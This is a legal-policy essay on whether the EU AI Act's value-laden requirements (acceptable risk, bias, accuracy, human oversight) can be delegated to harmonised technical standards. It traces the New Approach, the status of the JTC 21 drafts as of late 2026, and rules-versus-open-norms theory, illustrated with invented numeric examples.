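# Can value-laden AI requirements be delegated to technical specifications?

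## How EU law leaves technical detail to standards bodies

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI, but most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or assist the police. The company that develops such a system and markets it under its own name (the "provider") must keep the remaining risk acceptable, guard against discriminatory bias in the data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act does not quantify any of these duties. The detail is meant to come from technical standards, in which a standards body sets out specifications, tests or procedures that an engineer can follow.

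The EU has left the technical detail of its product rules to standards bodies for forty years. AI makes this method harder to apply because several of the AI Act's duties are value-laden, meaning that nobody can apply them without judging whose interests count and how much. For example, someone has to decide how many good applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject, and whether it matters if most of them are women. Whether a technical document can settle such matters involves three separate questions: whether anyone can write the duty as a measurable clause without losing its meaning, whether EU law allows the legislator to hand over the choice, and who ought to make it. The answers depend a good deal on how the European system works.

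### The New Approach

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical detail into its directives, one type of product at a time. Every member state had a veto, and progress was very slow. In a resolution of 7 May 1985 the Council, where national governments sit, adopted a "new approach". Legislation would fix only the essential requirements, meaning the general results that a product must achieve, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. Manufacturers could ignore those specifications, but national authorities had to presume that a product built to them met the law. Directives on toys (1988) and machinery (1989) followed this pattern. In 2008 the EU overhauled the scheme as the New Legislative Framework, to which the AI Act belongs.

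Toy safety shows why this delegation worked. EU law requires that the parts of a toy for children under three be too large to swallow or inhale. Under the European toy standard, EN 71-1, laboratories test this by putting the part into a small cylinder roughly the size of a child's throat at that age. If the part fits entirely inside, the toy fails, and two laboratories will get the same result. For machines, standards writers used the length of human arms and fingers to work out how far a guard must stand from a blade. This work also took some judgment, since somebody had to choose the cylinder, but everyone already agreed on the harm to prevent, and measurement could narrow most of the remaining disagreements. A legislator gives up little by leaving such matters to a committee of engineers, and the committee can revise its text without a new law.

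### From request to presumption of conformity

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 now governs the procedure and recognises three private organisations as European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical technology) and ETSI (for telecommunications). EN 18286, an AI standard on quality management, has gone through every stage, so it serves as the example here.

The process begins when the European Commission sends standards bodies a standardisation request. The current request for AI is the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871. It replaced a request from May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A standards body may refuse a request,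 but CEN and CENELEC had accepted the first one and were already working on the standards when it was replaced. A European standard made in response to such a request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Each harmonised standard for the AI Act must include an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to the Act's articles and lists any relevant requirement it does not cover.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the AI standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as counsellors and observers but do not write the text.

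A finished draft then goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies run the enquiry, and all interested parties may comment, according to slides on JTC 21 in a Council of the EU document. National members also vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the enquiry on the quality management draft closed at the end of January 2026 without the required approval. Too few members voted in favour, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC nonetheless approved the standard in June, as announced in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July.

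Publication by the standards bodies has no legal effect of its own under the Act. The Commission must first assess whether the standard answers its request and satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If so, the Commission cites the standard by publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Between the standard's publication in July and its citation in October, providers could buy and follow it but gained no presumption of conformity by doing so.

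Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the requirements the standard covers, but not any others. The European Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, since it is then up to public authorities to disprove conformity. Because harmonised standards are voluntary but have official legal effect, lawyers dispute whether they are part of the law.

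### What the AI Act leaves open

Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must reduce them until the residual risk (what remains after protective measures) "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment.

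Article 10 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine them for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against any it finds. Article 14 requires the system's design to let the people who supervise it in use understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

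Standards writers have to work out what words such as "acceptable", "sufficiently" and "appropriate" mean in practice, and the European Commission's request gives them little guidance. Its section on human oversight is two sentences long, and the second tells them to cover all the elements of Article 14. According to an earlier passage, this section will contain specific requirements for particular sectors or uses, but it contains none. The request is more detailed on accuracy. The Commission wants standards under which providers select, declare and reliably measure their own accuracy metrics and levels, with ready-made metrics for certain systems "where justified".

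When the legislator leaves a choice to the standards bodies, they may pass it on to the company that sells the system. The draft standard on risk management already does this. According to its abstract, in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard specifies no acceptable levels.

Article 40 of the Act attaches the presumption of conformity to cited standards. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical specifications, called common specifications, when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. As enacted in 2024, the article allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deliver standards that insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement and none expected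 within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption as harmonised standards but are somewhat more binding, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission whether it would use this power to replace deficient AI standards.

The mention of fundamental rights in Article 41 reflects a change from earlier product laws, which dealt overwhelmingly with physical safety, with a few exceptions such as the privacy clause in the EU's directive on radio equipment. The AI Act puts fundamental rights in general on the same footing as health and safety. The request therefore calls for standards that help to eliminate or minimise risks to the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also instructs CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise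 in that field, which suggests how far the work lies from their usual business. Engineers can look up body measurements such as the length of a forearm, but no comparable table exists for how much unequal treatment an applicant should have to bear.

### One provider's route to the CE mark

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among high-risk uses, so the company must meet the requirements described above and run a quality management system under Article 17. It writes technical documentation, builds in logging and prepares instructions for employers who will use the software.

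The company next carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the requirements. For recruitment software, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the company examines its own quality system, documentation and development process without having to involve an outside body. The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. After that, it may sell the product throughout the Union.

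If the Commission has cited standards on bias, oversight and risk, the company works through their clauses, keeps the test results and lists the standards in its technical documentation. If a national market surveillance authority later suspects that the ranking puts women at a disadvantage, it has to start from the presumption that the company complied with the Act. To win, it must show that the system breaches Article 10 despite following the standard, or that the problem lies in something the standard does not cover. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still bring a claim against the employer under ordinary discrimination law.

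If there is no cited standard, the company follows the same internal procedure and gets the same CE mark, but its documentation must also describe in detail the solutions it adopted. For bias, that would sensibly include which groups it compared, which fairness metric it used (a statistic that compares how a system treats different groups), what gap it tolerated and why. No public body has endorsed those choices in advance, and an authority that disagrees with them does not have to rebut a presumption of conformity. This is plainly worse for the company but less clearly worse for applicants, because the company has to give its own reasons instead of pointing to a clause in a standard.

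The lack of a standard also changes the procedure for some other systems. A provider of high-risk biometric systems can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

### The position in December 2026

At present the recruitment company can rely on one cited standard, EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises and documents its work. Of the requested standards, it bears least directly on applicants. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a route to conformity with Article 17 in particular. No harmonised standard yet supports a presumption of conformity on bias, oversight or acceptable risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, describes all the other requested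 standards as still under development.

The table below lists the main documents by the numbers used in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. Information in the last column that mentions February comes from the ETUC newsletter.

| Subject | Main article | Document | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
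| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | Under revision, February 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Under revision, February 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
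| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | With the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Part 2 of prEN 18229 under the February numbering | About to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

In February, a single draft still covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but JTC 21 has since split it into three. A separate international text on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may also come to support Article 12.

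The standards are late. The first request set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The second gave them until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, and they missed that too. In October 2025 they took what they called exceptional measures (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at public enquiry would skip the final formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The request expires on 28 February 2027. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman also called for more openness in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

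Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them, and its second recital gives the late preparation of standards as one of the reasons. Parliament voted for the amendment on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

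The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own EU safety laws, such as toys. Machinery is an exception because the amendment removes the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery law, according to the European Parliament press release *AI Act* (2026). According to the compliance software company Modulos, systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

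The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on whether the supporting measures were ready. Parliament and the Council replaced it with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recruitment company's duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the Commission has cited no standard on bias by then.

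## What it means to delegate a value judgment

CEN and CENELEC are drafting the missing AI standards. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman told the Commission that the two bodies must address "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices". The Commission replied that the "technical content" of a standard is a matter for the standards bodies, and that it has no power to interfere with that content if they follow the procedure and the result fits the law. On the Commission's view, classifying a choice as technical leaves it to the standards bodies, so it matters whether the classification is accurate.

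### Three questions

Delegating a value judgment raises three questions: whether anyone can turn the requirement into a measurable clause, whether the law lets a private body do so, and whether that body should. A yes to one does not settle the others. For example, a clause that lets hiring software reject women at most five percentage points more often than men is easy to write and check. Whether the EU may let a private committee choose the five-point limit depends on the treaties and the Court of Justice, and whether it should depends on who sits on the committee and who can overrule it. Other requirements are uncontroversial to delegate but hard to measure. Few people would object to specialists deciding how to make a product's instructions understandable, but readability formulas can give nonsense a good score because they mostly count the length of words and sentences.

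### Five decisions in one specification

Whoever writes a specification has to decide what to protect, which quantity to use as a proxy for it, how to measure that quantity, where to set the threshold, and who may depart from the result and why. In the toy test, the thing to protect is a small child's airway. The quantity is the size of the part, the measurement is an attempt to fit it into the cylinder, and the threshold is the cylinder's dimensions. A manufacturer may depart from the standard but must then show in another way that the toy is safe.

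For toys, the legislature decided what to protect and left most other decisions to engineers. Such decisions can matter a great deal. In a cigarette case before the Court of Justice, for example, the legislature had set the emission limits itself, and the dispute was over how to measure the emissions.

Under the drafting directives of ISO/IEC (2021), the two main international standards bodies, a requirement must consist of objectively verifiable criteria, and nobody who deviates from them may claim to follow the standard. The directives also ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. The AI Act's "sufficiently" and "appropriate" are subjective in the same way, so writers who follow the directives cannot simply copy them into a standard.

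The European Commission's criteria for reviewing harmonised standards are even more restrictive. A standard should allow no arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests, but it should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably. Replacing "appropriate" with something testable seems to require interpreting it.

### Outcomes, procedures and disclosure

A clause can require an outcome, a procedure or only disclosure. For software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, an outcome clause might require the software to detect at least 95% of the melanomas in a specified test. A procedure clause might require the provider to choose a minimum detection rate before testing, consult dermatologists and record its reasons. A disclosure clause would require the provider to publish the detection rate, whatever it turned out to be.

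An inspector can check compliance with any of these clauses, but only the outcome clause keeps a detector that misses half of all melanomas off the market. The procedure clause still lets the provider choose the threshold, as does the draft standard on risk management. The disclosure clause passes the choice to the hospital that buys the software, provided someone there reads the instructions.

ISO and IEC prefer standards that specify outcomes. Under their directives, a standard should state how stable and strong a table must be, not that it must have four wooden legs, and should usually leave out the manufacturing process, with exceptions such as pressure vessels. The directives also let suppliers choose the values of some characteristics freely and simply declare them, but not for health and safety requirements. The European Commission nevertheless relies on declaration in its request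 for AI standards, which leaves accuracy metrics and levels to providers. The same sentence of the request also asks for specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy". A standard can do both only if providers can be relied on to choose appropriate levels, or if somebody checks the levels they choose.

Standards writers have a good engineering reason not to specify outcomes. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, defend standards as the way to turn a legal duty into tasks, records and checks that different assessors can repeat. Because AI outputs vary from run to run, they would test whether measured properties stay stable, not whether outputs are identical. But they concede that a standard for all AI cannot set meaningful thresholds, because tolerance for error depends on each sector's risks and on what society expects. A miss rate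 that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

They propose putting thresholds in sector-specific supplements, such as minimum detection rates for clinical software. This makes sense as engineering, but it hands the value judgment to another committee, and few such supplements may ever appear. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, wants a small number of requirements for all sectors and sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary.

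### Is accuracy purely technical?

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that even accuracy, which seems the best candidate for a purely technical requirement, involves value judgments. They start with an app whose makers claim it detects melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could get about as many answers right. In their view, testing accuracy involves value judgments about which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what score is good enough.

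In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A finds 40 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while model B finds 90 and raises 110. The last column shows a program that labels every patient healthy.

| | Model A | Model B | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 20 | 110 | 0 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 92% | 88% | 90% |
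| Recall (share of ill patients found) | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | 67% | 45% | none raised |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the success rates for ill and healthy patients) | 69% | 89% | 50% |

A is the most accurate, and even the program that never finds anyone ill is more accurate than B, because accuracy gives a missed illness and a false alarm the same weight. Suppose instead that a missed illness is as bad as *w* false alarms. A's errors are then as bad as 60*w* + 20 false alarms and B's as bad as 10*w* + 110, so B is better when *w* is greater than 1.8.

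No test of the software can determine *w*. Doctors can find out how many of the patients the software misses get worse and how many false alarms lead to a needless biopsy. Surveys can show which risks people would accept, but somebody has to decide whether to survey patients, doctors or taxpayers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using such a factor at all rests on the controversial assumption that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of the health system.

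A more sophisticated metric does not avoid the problem. Balanced accuracy puts B well ahead, but using it on a test group with nine healthy patients for every ill one amounts to setting *w* at 9. That figure comes from the make-up of the group, regardless of how bad either error is.

The break-even point also depends on how many patients are ill. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill and each model's error rates stay the same, B finds five more ill patients than A and raises 99 more false alarms. B is then better only if a missed case is worse than 19.8 false alarms.

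Part of the choice is technical, because once somebody has set *w*, picking a model is arithmetic. When 100 patients are ill, a legislator can safely leave *w* to engineers, because almost everyone thinks that missing a serious illness is worse than two false alarms. When the comparison is with 19.8 false alarms, reasonable people may disagree, and the answer depends on the disease and on what follows a false alarm. Delegating a value judgment is therefore risky when reasonable people's answers would lead to different products. Recruitment is harder still, because a needless interview burdens the employer, while a wrongful rejection harms the applicant. Fairness metrics and limits on residual risk involve similar conflicts.

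Someone who prefers B to A must still decide whether B is good enough to sell. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that a lower score may be enough if it only supports general practitioners. A requirement to match human performance is ambiguous, since it could mean matching the average doctor or the best one.

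A developer who wants the same mix of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis in every sample of test data must either use a very large dataset or accept an imperfect match, which can hide poor results for a group such as black women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standard on accuracy to focus on procedure and leave most of these choices to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies.

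### Veale's list

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Michael Veale lists choices that standards bodies would have to make under the Commission's 2021 proposal. The final Act is worded differently in places, but it leaves most of these choices open.

| Article | Choices on Veale's list |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Whether stereotyping counts as a harm, as well as a lost job or loan; whether to consider risks to groups; whether to consult the people affected |
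| 10, data | How much evidence an assumption needs; from whose point of view data are "relevant"; which kinds of bias to look for |
| 12, logging | How much to record, since monitoring risks to more rights means collecting more data |
| 14, human oversight | Which of two equally plausible explanations to show; how unsure a system must be before it warns the user |
| 15, accuracy | Which metrics to allow; whether any score is too low; whether laboratory tests are enough without trials in real use |

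Veale warns against treating bias, the most visible issue, as the core of the problem. He considers the assumptions behind a dataset inherently political. Crime records, for example, contain only the crimes that somebody observed. A developer who uses them to measure crime has chosen to measure observed crime, and no threshold set later can correct that choice.

Veale doubts that standards bodies can stay neutral. A single standard for all AI systems would have to be so general that it more or less copied the Act. He finds it ridiculous to apply the same text to software that helps judges and software that monitors a telecoms network. The more specific the standard, the more value judgments its writers have to make. He argues that leaving the choices to providers is also a value judgment, because a provider that follows the standard still gets the presumption of conformity.

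His point about providers holds only if the committee presents the standard as covering what it leaves open. Suppose an accuracy standard fixed how to measure and declare a detection rate, but its Annex Z stated that the standard did not cover whether the rate was appropriate. Providers would gain no presumption of conformity on that point, and an authority could challenge the rate directly. But such a standard would be less useful to companies, so a committee has some reason to claim broader coverage.

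### The comparison with ordinary engineering

Engineers can fairly reply that safety standards have always contained value judgments and mostly work well. For example, the Joint Research Centre explains that the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, recommend levels of reliability for three classes of structure, based on the consequences of failure. Setting those levels meant, in effect, deciding how small a chance of collapse is acceptable, and that chance is smaller for a concert hall than for a barn.

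A requirement that involves a value judgment can still be suitable for a standard, but it does not follow that the standards body should make the final decision. Under the Eurocodes, the level of safety "is, and remains, within the competence of the Member States", according to the Joint Research Centre's *Eurocodes national implementation*. States should use the recommended values unless local geography, geology, climate or "specific levels of protection" make a different value necessary, according to a 2003 Commission recommendation quoted in the Joint Research Centre's *Nationally Determined Parameters*. Engineers provide the calculation method and a default value, and a public authority takes responsibility for the final number.

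Writers of building standards also get better feedback than writers of AI standards. When a roof collapses, investigators look for the cause and the committee can revise the standard. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects will often never find out, so a badly chosen threshold could stay in use for years.

The AI Act has no system of national parameters. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission's power to adopt common specifications, which would let a public body set the values for the whole EU. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use this power for now, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

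## Rules, open norms and the price of precision

Whether the Commission or a standards body sets the values for AI systems, it must also decide how precisely to state them. Legal theorists have argued about precision since the nineteenth century, but their use of the word "standard" can mislead engineers, because they mean an open norm such as "reasonable care" rather than a detailed technical specification.

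### Two meanings of "standard"

Lawyers contrast rules with standards, also called open norms. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy 1976) gives good faith, due care, fairness and reasonableness as examples. To apply one, a judge has to establish the facts and then assess them in light of the law's purposes. A technical standard, by contrast, consists mostly of rules, such as the rule that a toy fails if a part fits inside the test cylinder. A lawyer who calls the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" a standard and an engineer who complains that the Act still lacks one are therefore both right, because the engineer means rules that would replace the open norm.

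Technical standards can contain open norms too, so publishing a standard on a requirement does not by itself make the requirement precise. The draft standard on risk management, for example, leaves the level of acceptable risk as open as Article 9 does.

### Why legislators leave words open

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the classic explanation in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. In his example, a rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture". He attributed it partly to language, but he thought that better wording could not remove it, because legislators cannot foresee every case and so have not fully settled what they want. In the park example, nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for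 children's play until a case like the toy car comes up.

Hart describes several ways that legal systems deal with this. Where one fact, such as a killing, nearly always outweighs the other circumstances, the legislature can write a rule with a few exceptions. Where situations vary but ordinary experience is a good guide, the law demands reasonable care and lets courts correct people afterwards. Where industries differ too much for the legislature to foresee their problems, it can set a general requirement, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave an administrative body to write rules for each industry, perhaps after an inquiry and a hearing.

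The EU's New Approach resembles this last technique, except that a private body writes the rules and, for AI, writes them mainly for all industries at once. Hart wrote that such a body must exercise discretion, not merely fill in technical detail, because no single answer is correct and the best it can find is a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. His account describes the choice of a tolerable gap between men and women better than the Commission's phrase "technical content" does.

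Hart also pointed out that, for some matters, having a rule is more important than which rule it is. Countries do equally well driving on the left or the right. Much technical standardisation is like this. Auditors need AI systems to record events in a common format, for example, but few people care which format the committee picks.

### Rules that catch too much or too little

A minimum driving age of sixteen fits its purpose imperfectly. It is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds onto it. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that a provision is a rule only to the extent that officials follow it even in these cases. If they set it aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose, it is only a rule of thumb. American regulators treat their four-fifths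 rule on hiring rates in roughly this way.

By this test a cited harmonised standard is a moderately strong rule. A provider may depart from it, and an authority may disregard it but must then prove that the system breaches the Act. Schauer distinguishes presumptions that deal with missing facts from presumptions that give extra weight to one side's reasons. The presumption of conformity resembles the first kind, since the authority treats the system as compliant until evidence shows otherwise. But further evidence cannot settle whether a five-point gap in rejection rates is "appropriate", so on such questions the presumption in practice gives extra weight to the committee's opinion.

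In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) shows how hard it is to write a rule that avoids these errors. Suppose a regulator wants airline pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. It could ban pilots from flying after they turn 60, as US law then did. It could ban any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors, and disqualify pilots with certain combinations.

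Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds some safe pilots and lets some dangerous ones fly. The ban on unreasonable risk seems faithful to the aim, but two doctors may well apply it differently. The tables could be objective and accurate, but they would be laborious to use. Diver calls the three qualities transparency (people agree on what the words mean), congruence (the results fit the aim) and accessibility (people can apply the text without much effort). Increasing one usually reduces another. Exempting "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds would make the age limit vague. An exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear, but that test has little to do with flying.

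### When a rule pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from open norms by when they get their content. The lawmaker gives a rule its content before people act, and a court or authority gives an open norm its content afterwards. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), he treats the level of detail separately. Diver's tables are therefore as much a rule as the age limit, and a regulator who finds a rule too crude can write a more detailed one instead of returning to an open norm.

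The research needed to make a norm precise can be done before or after the norm is written, and this timing determines who does it and how often. Writing a rule takes a lot of work because somebody has to study the problem in advance, but the rule is then easy to apply. With an open norm, which takes little work to write, companies, authorities and courts have to work out the meaning case by case.

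In an invented example, a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while an open norm costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. Over *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the open norm costs 10 + 4*n*, so the rule is cheaper when there are more than 30 cases. Now suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in some cases and each mistake costs 20.

| Cases the rule misjudges | Cost of the rule over *n* cases | Rule is cheaper after |
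|---|---|---|
| None | 100 + *n* | 30 cases |
| 5% | 100 + 2*n* | 45 cases |
| 10% | 100 + 3*n* | 90 cases |
| 15% | 100 + 4*n* | never |

These figures understate the open norm's cost because they assume that people always apply it correctly. If people misjudge 10% of cases, also at a cost of 20 each, the open norm costs 6 per case, and even the rule that is wrong 15% of the time becomes cheaper after 45 cases. The rule's error rate therefore means little unless it is compared with that of the people who would otherwise decide.

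The result also depends on the loss assigned to each mistake. If that loss is 60 instead of 20, a rule that misjudges only 5% of cases never does better than an open norm that people apply correctly. In recruitment, the loss includes the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant. Engineers can estimate how often a rule will misjudge cases, but setting the size of the loss raises the same difficulty as weighing a missed melanoma against a false alarm.

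### Does high-risk AI meet the conditions?

Rules work best when many similar cases arise, people agree on the aim, and the rules stay valid long enough to justify the work of writing them. High-risk AI only partly meets these conditions.

A recruitment system may rank a million applicants, but it is one case with very high stakes for a provider or an authority, because the Act regulates the system. Diver similarly expects drafters of licensing rules to care more about congruence than about simple wording, because licensing decisions are often few, large and concerned with predicting future conduct. He excepts decisions that are numerous and individually minor, such as driving licences. Clearing a recruitment system for sale looks more like chartering a bank, one of his case studies, than like licensing a driver.

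The comparison with licences is limited by an important difference in who applies the criteria. Diver assumes that trained officials apply licensing criteria, and he thinks their training and supervision make up for some vagueness. Under internal control, the provider of recruitment software applies the criteria to its own product.

The cases are also not very similar, since the high-risk list ranges from recruitment to policing. Kennedy notes that the wider a rule's scope, the worse it fits its purpose. This counts against the Joint Research Centre's preference for a few requirements that cover all sectors, at least where those requirements contain thresholds. Narrower rules fit better, but Kennedy warns that they create disputes about which one applies. An agency that uses software to match nurses with temporary shifts might fall under a rule on recruitment or one on allocating work, and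 the two might set different limits.

People agree more on the aims of some duties than of others. Hardly anyone objects to a system recording when somebody used it, and the main argument against recording more is privacy. No single concern dominates the choice of a hiring threshold, where a stricter limit on one kind of error usually means more of another.

Writing the rules also takes time and effort. JTC 21 has existed since June 2021, and most of the AI standards that the Commission requested are still unfinished. Diver would expect part of this delay. He argues that agreement gets harder as the number of participants grows and their values diverge, and that collective bodies therefore drift towards open wording. The draft on risk management sets no levels, which fits his prediction, although its breadth alone might explain the omission. AI products also change quickly. In the example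 above, a rule that misjudges 5% of cases breaks even after 45 cases, so a committee that has to rewrite it after 40 would have done better with an open norm.

Finally, the rules are being written before there is experience to base them on. Hart warned that rigid definitions settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Under an open norm, courts gradually develop narrower rules as they decide cases. This is so common that the US Supreme Court sometimes forbids lower courts to continue it, a practice that Coenen examines in *Rules Against Rulification*. The AI Act's duties for recruitment systems begin only in December 2027, so no court has yet applied them and a committee writing now has no decisions to draw on.

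Together, these conditions favour rules for test methods, record formats and how providers declare their results. They give much weaker support to a single numerical limit on bias or residual risk.

### The case for precision

There is still a serious case for such limits. Kennedy traces two arguments for rules back to Rudolf von Ihering, a nineteenth-century German jurist. The first is that rules provide certainty. A company that knows the permitted gap in advance can design its software to stay within it, whereas under an open norm it may learn the limit only when an authority orders the product off the market. The second is that rules restrain officials, who find it harder to act on bias or political preference when everyone can see what the rule requires.

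Another argument for precision is equal treatment. Two recruitment systems with the same results should fare the same in Lisbon and Helsinki, and a number makes that more likely than the word "appropriate" does. Bernstein (2025) argues in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* that the US Supreme Court's open norms often lead lower courts to inconsistent results. But as Sullivan (1992) explains in *The Supreme Court, 1991 Term*, both camps claim fairness. Defenders of open norms object that a rule treats people alike when they share the one feature it mentions, even if they differ in every other way that matters.

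Clear rules are also easier to enforce, especially when enforcement is spread across many officials. Diver had earlier studied how four US agencies set fines, and the agency with the largest caseload, which oversees mine safety, had the most clear-cut criteria. Four agencies are weak evidence, but the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, which relies on authorities in 27 member states with very different resources.

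Schauer's argument is the hardest to answer. He accepts that faithful rule-following produces some unjust and even silly results. But people also make mistakes without a rule, so a rule should be compared with the decisions they would actually make. Under the AI Act, the provider is the first to decide what "appropriate" means, and it profits from a lenient reading. Even a crude limit might work better than the provider's judgment, and a trade union could check compliance without access to the provider's reasoning.

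Precision can also backfire. In *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (2021), Almendares and Gilbert model a state that lacks the means to enforce its laws. When it ignores breaches of a clear rule, companies learn that it is weak and break the rule more freely. Under an unenforced open norm, they cannot tell whether the state is weak or thinks they complied, so some go on complying. In *Problems with Rules* (1995), Cass Sunstein argues that rules also help people who want to evade the law's purpose, and can lead people to exercise discretion covertly. An employer bound by a rule about who gets an interview could invite more women and then reject them.

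### Would better prediction make the choice unnecessary?

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that technology will free lawmakers from choosing between rules and open norms. The legislature would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, which they call micro-directives. Instead of a fixed speed limit or a duty to drive carefully, a driver would receive a speed for the particular road and weather. The command would be as clear as a rule and as well suited to the circumstances as an open norm.

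They are right about part of the problem. Diver's tables were laborious because a person had to look everything up, and a computer can do that instantly. Drafting and applying detailed instructions also takes much less work with AI models than it did in 2015.

Easier prediction need not lead to micro-directives, however. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* concludes nearly the opposite, that computing power favours open norms because it helps people predict how courts will apply them. With the invented figures, for example, if software cuts the cost of applying the open norm from 4 to 2 per case, an error-free rule needs 90 cases to break even instead of 30. If the cost falls to 1, the rule never breaks even.

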